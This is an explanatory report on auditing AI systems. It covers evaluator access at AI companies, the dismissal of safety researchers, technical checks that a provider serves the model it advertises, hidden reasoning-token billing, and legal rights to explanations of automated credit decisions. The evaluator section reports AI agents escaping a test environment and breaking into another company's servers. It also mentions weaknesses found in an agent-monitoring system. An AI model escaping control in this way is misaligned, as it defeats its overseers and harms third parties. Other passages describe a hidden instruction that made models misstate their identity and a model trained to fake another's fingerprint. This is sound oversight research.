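The law sometimes requires an audit, but usually one that the company carries out or pays for. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who work for the company, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. They list six enacted laws with audit requirements as of 2024. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent external auditor and publish a summary. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly external audits of the largest online platforms and search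 engines, and no auditor may serve for more than ten years in a row. Europe's data protection law and Canada's rules for federal agencies rely mostly on the organisation's own assessment. Of the six, only the EU's AI Act gives a role to auditors that Cen and Alur class as third-party, and only for some systems.

California's privacy law requires some businesses to submit risk assessments to a regulator but lets them leave out trade secrets. A platform might regard much of what an auditor wants to know as a trade secret.

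### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside auditors' access to the strongest models has depended mostly on private agreements. According to Casper and colleagues, as far as anyone knew in early 2024, these auditors had received little more than query access and summary documents. This changed considerably in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

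OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that their visits totaled six days. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with full access to records, an auditor needs enough time to read them.

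The two organisations also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between July 21 and August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

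In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He wrote that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

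### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

The researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave them were pretexts. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the company to remove it. In a public letter, the three warned that the dismissals had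 discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo, the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

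Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. Whoever is right, the dispute matters for audits, because an evaluator depends on employees who can explain a confusing log or mention a problem that nobody has written down. If employees don't know exactly what they may share, it is safest for them to say little. A written rule about what they may share, agreed before the audit starts, would protect both honest employees and the company's secrets.

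### Two kinds of agreement

A week after the dispute became public, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe much broader terms than those of OpenAI's summer pilot. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

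OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
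|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Selected models and records | A handful of models, with their full chains of thought, and selected safety tests |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must know about talks with others | OpenAI approves staff in advance |
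| Publication | No approval needed, and narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and nothing may appear about models that only OpenAI uses |

Under an additional restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

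Critics argued that the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages, where employees discuss problems. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

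In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such checks were a central purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. A bank that wants to know whether a model treats its applicants fairly will also learn little from the assessments, because they concern whether models deceive or undermine their developers.

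A further dispute began within weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports concern among Nightingale's researchers that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Whoever is right about the agreement, an auditor that needs a company's permission has little power when the company interprets the agreed scope narrowly.

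### Amodei's proposal for a law

Legislation could change that. On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI models, with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that the government could block models that independent testing found unsafe.

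Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, for example, whereas the current evaluators stay only with the company's permission. A legal right of entry would fix that weakness, but it would also raise the question of who selects and pays the evaluators, because a company that chooses among several could favour the least demanding one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should select them.

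Mowshowitz doubts that requiring risk reports and testing would do much to constrain a company determined to get around the requirements. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suggests that embedded evaluators might help, but notes that the companies have not yet given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### What confidentiality should limit

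A company's concern about giving auditors access is legitimate, because each additional person with access could leak a secret or become a target for thieves. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds details of its model architecture because evaluators may also work with other companies. A report on how agents escaped monitoring could also help someone do it again, so it is reasonable to delay publication until the company has fixed the fault.

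Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce these risks without limiting auditors to queries. One is "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor works on the platform's machines and can use every white-box technique in their comparison except copying the weights. A platform can also provide a secure room, and contracts can impose penalties for leaks, as they do in other audited industries. At Anthropic, METR also keeps its embedded team's work hidden from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects.

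These measures control what information leaves the company and have little effect on what the auditor can discover. Letting the company choose which models, records and employees the auditor sees does much more damage to an audit, because a problem may lie in whatever the company left out. Security can justify some of those choices. For example, an auditor testing for deception may not need the exact design of the network. But security doesn't explain why an auditor who has already signed a confidentiality agreement should need approval to talk to a particular engineer.

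Redactions to a public audit report don't limit what the auditor knows, but they may remove evidence that readers need to check a conclusion. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it plans to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. With that list, readers of the public report will at least know which questions Transluce could not investigate.

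## Checking which model ran and what it did

If an auditor approves a platform's lending model on Monday and a bank sends the platform an application on Tuesday, the bank gets back only a score. It can't tell from the score whether the platform used the audited model, a cheaper one, or an update that nobody outside the platform has tested. The bank would know which model it was using if it ran the model on its own machines.

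Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call it model substitution when a provider advertises one model and answers with another. The replacement may be a smaller model from the same family, an unrelated model, or the same model with its weights stored less precisely. The last option is tempting because a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, but only 70 at one byte. A provider may also substitute a model without meaning to deceive, for example by rerouting requests when the advertised model is busy.

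### Resellers that fail the test

Some of the clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developers' permission, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers. They also ran a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to specially written questions with those of known models. Of the 24 model connections they tested, 11 failed.

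These results are not evidence against Google or OpenAI, whose own services were the standard of comparison. They also don't quite prove that other services substituted a different model. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fingerprint match with a different model supports that suspicion but doesn't confirm it, and that an unstable service can also give bad answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to fake a stronger one's fingerprint, so passing a fingerprint test doesn't guarantee that a service is running the model it claims.

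### Comparing the answers

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues defeated this check by adding a hidden instruction that told other companies' models to call themselves Meta's LLaMA. Even without the instruction, the models gave correct details of their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

A program can also learn to recognise a model's writing style. In earlier research, such programs told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one family with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their own lower-precision copies, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

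Lower precision is hard to detect because it changes most weights slightly and the answers hardly at all. In a format with steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.6137 becomes 0.61. Over thousands of weights, many of these small errors cancel out. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a question with "Yes" 30% of the time, and the lower-precision copy does so 30.4% of the time. A customer would need about 207,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of noticing the difference, by the formula for comparing two groups' approval rates. Fewer than 20 questions to each would be enough to tell the resellers' 37% from Google's 84%.

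A provider can shrink the difference further by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If that share is s, the probability of any given answer is

P(mixed) = (1 − s) × P(advertised) + s × P(cheaper)

The gap between the mixed and advertised models is then s times the original gap. If s is 20%, the gap shrinks from 0.4 percentage points to 0.08, so the customer needs 25 times as many answers, or about five million.

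Better tests use more than the first word. One of them, model equality testing, collects many answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted reference copy. It then counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token:

MMD² = (average matches within the provider's answers) + (average matches within the reference answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

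If both sets come from the same model, the result should be near zero, as in 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If answers from different sets match in only 10 positions, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. The program then mixes the answers and splits them into two random sets many times to see how often chance alone gives a result at least that high.

Cai and colleagues tried this test on large models and their 8-bit copies, using 25 prompts. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

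False accusations are a serious problem in practice because honest providers run the same model on different chips and software, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness in two models and sent 100 queries to several providers, but the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for these differences. Its method looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any reasonable setting. The paper tested the method on 26 honest connections and six substitute models. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. When rival tests allowed for the same honest variation, they had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

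*API-TAIL* needs the advertised model's weights to score the answers, so it can't check a closed model. The same limit applies to comparing log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software checks, but the provider has to supply the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none.

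Customers of a closed model can still repeat old questions and compare the new answers with the ones they saved. This could reveal a large unannounced change, such as the shifts in ChatGPT's behaviour that researchers recorded in 2023, unless the provider recognises the questions and sends them to the original model.

### Committing to one set of weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. A platform can therefore publish the code for its weights, which cryptographers call a commitment, without revealing the weights themselves. An auditor working on the platform's machines can calculate the code for the model being tested and include it in the audit report.

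If the platform later publishes a different code, customers know that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters. The platform could also keep the audited file on disk and use a different model to answer customers, so they need a way to check that each answer came from the committed weights.

One fast way is to commit to the computation too and then check samples of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the activations behind an answer, then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388.3 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof of one run of Llama-2-7B. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it assumes that different models' activations are distinguishable.

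A customer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a platform cheats on 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The platform must make each commitment before it learns which answers the customer will check.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that an output came from running the committed weights on a given input, without revealing the weights. Because a network mostly multiplies and adds, many proof systems use sumcheck, a method for checking large sums.

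In a small example, the formula is g(x, y) = 3x + 2y + xy. The platform claims that its values add up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The platform sends the sum with x left open, 7x + 2. The customer checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The customer picks a random value, say x = 5, for which 7x + 2 is 37. The platform sends g with x fixed at 5, which is 7y + 15. The customer checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 15 + 22 = 37.
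3. The customer picks another random value, say y = 4, for which 7y + 15 is 43. The customer then calculates g(5, 4) directly and also gets 43.

To claim a total of 12, the platform would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 8x + 2. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value (42 instead of 37 at x = 5). The platform then has to keep lying until the last step, where the customer calculates the true value.

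This saves no work for four terms, but 30 rounds are enough for a sum of a billion terms. In a real proof, the commitments supply the values for the final check, and further steps hide the numbers the platform wants to keep private.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most for many systems, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one layer of a model with seven billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. AI chips are designed for fast, imprecise arithmetic, while proofs need exact whole numbers and must account for every activation.

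Proofs are getting faster quickly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers from a small Gemma 3 model at about 86 tokens a minute, so 1,000 tokens take nearly 12 minutes. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than 100 times larger. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take 19 seconds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists the system's limits at the time, including a maximum context of 16,000 tokens and matrix multiplication in 8-bit whole numbers. Attestable had not named its proof system, so outsiders could not examine the basis of its security.

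A lender might not need anything so fast. noze also cites 2.2 seconds on one processor core for an image network with 15.2 million weights. A lending model with a few dozen inputs could be much smaller, and a delay of a few seconds hardly matters to someone waiting for a loan.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company can also prove that published test results came from a particular private model. If the commitment in that proof matches the one attached to a customer's answer, the same model produced both the test results and the answer.

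A valid proof is easy to misread. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a model with the size and structure of a large one compute no more than a small one would. The proof would be valid, but the customer would have overpaid. The proof software can also be faulty. In a modified version of zkLLM that they tested, altered weights passed verification because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim. Most customers can't check such code and will have to rely on someone who has checked it.

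### Hardware that signs for what it runs

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer's hardware, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs inside it. Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with one that an auditor has approved. The approved software must also check the model's weights against their published hash, because otherwise it could load any model.

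Secure hardware slows a model far less than producing a proof does. Cai and colleagues measured a 2.9% loss of throughput on an Nvidia H100 chip when it served 64 requests at once, and 15.4% when it served one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports losses of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

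The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the platform. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the H100 protects against. This exception matters because the platform or its data centre has the chip in its building. Secure hardware therefore protects well against quiet cost-cutting and careless updates, but less well against a provider that is prepared to tamper with its own machines.

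It also requires the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues note that the software has to be open to inspection, because a measurement is of little use to someone who doesn't know what was measured. Many customers have only a log, which, as noze points out, can prove that a request took place but not which weights produced the response.

| Check | What it can show | Who can use it | Measured cost | What the customer must still trust |
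|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Whether the answers look typical of the advertised model | Anyone with a reference model or saved answers | Under $0.16 in API charges for one 200-request audit | That the provider doesn't recognise the test |
| Commitment to weights | Whether the committed file has changed | Anyone, after an auditor has matched the code to the file | One calculation per version | That the platform uses the file |
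| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed weights produced this answer | Anyone with the proof and the checking software | 249 to 341 times the normal running time for one layer | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Secure hardware | That approved software is running on a genuine chip | Anyone who knows the approved measurement | About 1% to 8% of throughput on a busy, well-configured system | The manufacturer and the chip's physical security |

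### Paying for text that nobody can see

Billing for reasoning models raises a similar problem, because providers that hide the chain of thought still charge for every token of it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many hidden tokens four OpenAI models used for each visible one.

| Model | Hidden tokens per visible token | Share of output that is hidden |
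|---|---|---|
| o1 | 38.71 | 97.5% |
| o3 | 25.35 | 96.2% |
| o3-mini | 46.33 | 97.9% |
| o4-mini | 25.03 | 96.2% |

At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, a 100-token answer with the average amount of reasoning would cost about 24 cents, of which less than one cent would be for text the customer could read.

A provider could report too many tokens, or pad the reasoning with filler that takes little compute to generate. Sun and colleagues present these as risks that the incentives create, not as things a company is known to have done. They also mention that a provider could instruct the model to think in as many steps as it can. Checking the count would not expose this, because the model does generate the tokens.

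*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check by a trusted third-party auditor that never receives the full reasoning. For each hidden token, the provider calculates an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning) and combines it with an embedding of the surrounding block of text. The provider hashes each result into a code, then hashes the codes together in pairs until only one remains, which it gives to the auditor.

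If the customer disputes a bill, the auditor asks for the embeddings of some randomly chosen tokens and the codes that connect them to the final code. For a bill with 2,624 hidden tokens, 12 codes are enough to connect any one token. This catches a provider that invents a token count without producing matching text. To catch filler, two small networks estimate whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

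CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills in tests on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It detected 40.1% of them when only 10% of the tokens were forged. A customer who independently checked five such bills would have a 92% chance of catching the provider at least once, but checking more bills only helps if honest bills rarely fail the check.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, raise a harder objection in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*. They argue that hashes offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to expose. Their tool, PALACE, estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. In their headline result, 63.81% of its estimates were within 33% of the true number. For a bill with 2,624 hidden tokens, any estimate from about 1,760 to 3,490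 would count as correct, so PALACE can't settle a dispute over a 10% difference. It may work better on the total of many bills, where errors can cancel out. The provider must also supply the sample reasoning that PALACE learns from, and somebody has to verify those samples.

Secure hardware might be a better solution, since approved software could count the tokens and sign the total. The customer would then know that the model generated the text, but not whether that much text was necessary.

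### The case for decentralised services

Some researchers think the underlying mistake is depending on one company at all. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterweights and Complementarities*, argue that AI naturally concentrates power, because only a few companies have enough data and can afford training runs that cost more than $100 million. They want to spread data, computing and decisions among many participants using blockchains, which are shared records that no single participant can rewrite. They also want governments to fund open models. They concede that using a blockchain doesn't by itself make a system decentralised.

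*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing an audit among many participants, because a single auditor can be biased, come under attack or keep its methods secret. The system splits a model's written reasoning into pieces and distributes them among programs, language models and human experts, who stake money on their votes. Huang, Tan and colleagues calculate that the result stays correct even if 30% of participants are dishonest, and that honest auditors make a profit. No auditor receives enough of the text to copy the provider's methods.

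In one of their examples, two models calculate a heart patient's stroke risk, and both arrive at the correct score of 2. One model confuses the patient's age with other measurements and skips a rule, but these mistakes happen not to affect this patient's score, so an auditor who saw only the scores would approve both models.

This is a good reason to read the reasoning, and sharing the work among auditors makes it harder to corrupt the result by bribing one of them. But TRUST was only 72.4% accurate. It also audits the written reasoning, which can leave out things that influenced the answer, and adding more honest voters doesn't fix that if they all read the same text.

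Decentralisation does not make the network itself readable either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant guarantee as computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. A decentralised service could give this assurance for the three-unit loan network and its score of −0.24. The applicant would then know for certain which 19 numbers led to the refusal, but would still not understand why more time in the same job had counted against them.

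The assurance also costs money. If three computers run every request and compare results, the service needs about three times the computing power, and it has to remove the rounding differences that can make correct results differ between machines. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a system that avoids most of this repetition by combining secure hardware with occasional zero-knowledge proofs. In simulations, the system kept 99% of a centralised service's throughput for an extra $0.07 per query. That is negligible for a bank processing a loan application, but it would add $70,000 a day to the cost of running a chatbot with a million daily queries. Allen and colleagues say that developers of decentralised AI have concentrated on showing that it is possible and still need to compare its cost directly with that of centralised services. They also note that blockchains don't keep data confidential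 by default, which matters when the data are people's finances.

### What open weights solve

A bank that downloads an open model and runs it itself doesn't need most of these checks. It knows which file it is using, nobody can update the model without the bank knowing, and it can read the whole chain of thought. But it has to pay for computers and staff. A model with 70 billion weights at full precision needs at least two 80-gigabyte processors, even when few customers apply for loans. The bank also gives up the strongest closed models.

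If the bank rents the open model from a hosting company to save money, there is again a risk that the company will substitute a different model. The bank is still better off than with a closed model, because anyone can run a reference copy of the open model and compare the outputs.

Open weights also let far more people study how a model works. Ladner and Althoff's tests with paraphrases, for example, relied on openly available models. But open weights give outside researchers only the access that developers of closed models already have, and those developers still can't fully interpret their own networks.

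## What the law requires a person to be told

Applicants can't run a platform's model or inspect its weights, so what they learn about a refusal depends largely on what the law requires companies to tell them. In the European Union, the leading case began with a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing too low. CK wanted to know how the credit-scoring company that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

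According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain. The company appealed, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to tell CK nothing more. It had already given her the score and told her that certain data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this didn't show her how the company had reached the score, and that the company hadn't properly justified disclosing so little. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the company had done enough.

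CK went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed a contradiction. According to the Advocate General's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the information CK had received implied a particularly high credit rating, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she couldn't afford even €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to list what CK would need to understand her score. The list included the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted details of at least 25 other people whom the company had scored by the same rule at about the same time. But the formula might be a trade secret, and the other people had a right to privacy. The Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice, which interprets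 EU law for national courts, how much a company has to reveal.

The Court ruled on February 27, 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, a form of counterfactual explanation.

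A company that considers some of the information a trade secret, or other people's private data, has to give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

This procedure makes it harder for a company to give a false explanation, because an official can compare the explanation with the formula. However, the Vienna court had pointed out that a person who never sees the details may be unable to check or challenge the decision, and has to rely on the official. With a deep network, the official would also need experts and a way to run the model.

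The Court answered more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and her case then went back to Vienna. Other customers may not have to wait as long, because in March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the industry body for financial service providers about the ruling (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### Who has to explain a rented score

Richard de la Tour cites the Court's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. That judgment makes it difficult for Dun & Bradstreet to argue that the decision was the phone operator's, even though the operator refused the contract. An applicant can therefore ask the company that holds the model for an explanation, as well as the bank that rents it.

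Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies.

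Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the AI Act should matter most when a loan officer considers a score alongside other evidence. The bank can then explain how much the score counted, but it may not be able to explain the score itself unless its contract requires the platform to help.

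| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those that a deployer bases on certain high-risk systems | Credit refusals and some unfavourable changes to existing credit |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the processing, which may be the one that produces the score | The deployer | The lender |
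| What the person must learn | Which data the company used, and how | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Unclear | In force, but without the official guidance on AI |

### The AI Act's uncertain start

On paper, people have had the right in Article 86 since August 2, 2026, the general starting date for the AI Act. A few weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act. It moved the main rules on high-risk systems, which make up the first three sections of Chapter III, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

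People may not be able to use the right in Article 86 yet, for two reasons. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems already on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this could exempt a lender's present system from Article 86 even after December 2027. A platform that keeps changing its models might lose the exemption, but the Act doesn't define how large a change has to be. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

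An applicant who wants an explanation now would do better to rely on the GDPR. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, calls on the EU to issue guidelines on how the two rights fit together. It also recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without being asked, and promptly give reasons if they refuse.

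### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out the details, which come from Regulation B and its official interpretation. The lender must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

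The lender can also choose how to identify the principal reasons. The official interpretation gives two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. These methods suit a points card, where every factor has its own score. A deep network has no separate score for each factor, so the lender has to produce one with an attribution method.

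In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, stated in a guidance circular that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty to give accurate reasons as any other lender. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that such lenders could not tick reasons on its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately describe the real ones. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

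The duty has not changed, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, argues that the reasoning in the circulars also still holds, since guidance never had the force of law and the CFPB did not say any of it was wrong. A court could still find that reasoning persuasive. But lenders no longer have official guidance that a network's complexity is no excuse.

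### A notice that hides an error

A lawful notice may reveal little, as the three-unit loan network shows. An applicant with an income of $40,000, two years in the same job, one missed payment and debts at 30% of income scored −0.24, and the bank refused the loan. Suppose the record is wrong and the applicant started the job only six months ago. With the correct entry, the score would have been 0.045, and the bank would have lent.

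The bank compares refused applicants with people who only just passed. Suppose the typical person in that group has the same income, debts and missed payment, but has been in the job for six months. Time in the job then accounts for the whole difference, so the bank writes:

> We are unable to approve your application for credit. Principal reason: length of employment.

This reason is true because it describes a factor that the network scored, and the bank doesn't have to add that the network penalises longer employment. But the applicant will probably assume that six months was too short. The reason seems to fit the facts, so the applicant has no obvious cause to check the record. They may even stay in the job for another year before reapplying, which would lower the score further.

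US law separately lets people see and dispute their credit reports, but this applicant has no particular reason to do so. The notice would have been more useful if it had stated the value the bank used, such as "length of employment (two years)". The bank could add those two words without understanding the network.

An error can also affect a factor that the notice never mentions. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons. The procedure uses Shapley's formula to divide the gap between the applicant's risk score and an approved person's score among the factors, then reports the factors with the largest shares.

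In their example, a late payment adds 3 to the risk score, and a large number of recent credit checks adds 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4, but only when they occur together. The formula assigns 2 to each, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payment and the credit checks. To see what happens when the applicant corrects one entry, suppose we add a rule that the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 above the approved person.

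| Corrected entry | In the notice? | Remaining gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.5 | Refusal |
| Late payment | Yes | 6.5 | Refusal |
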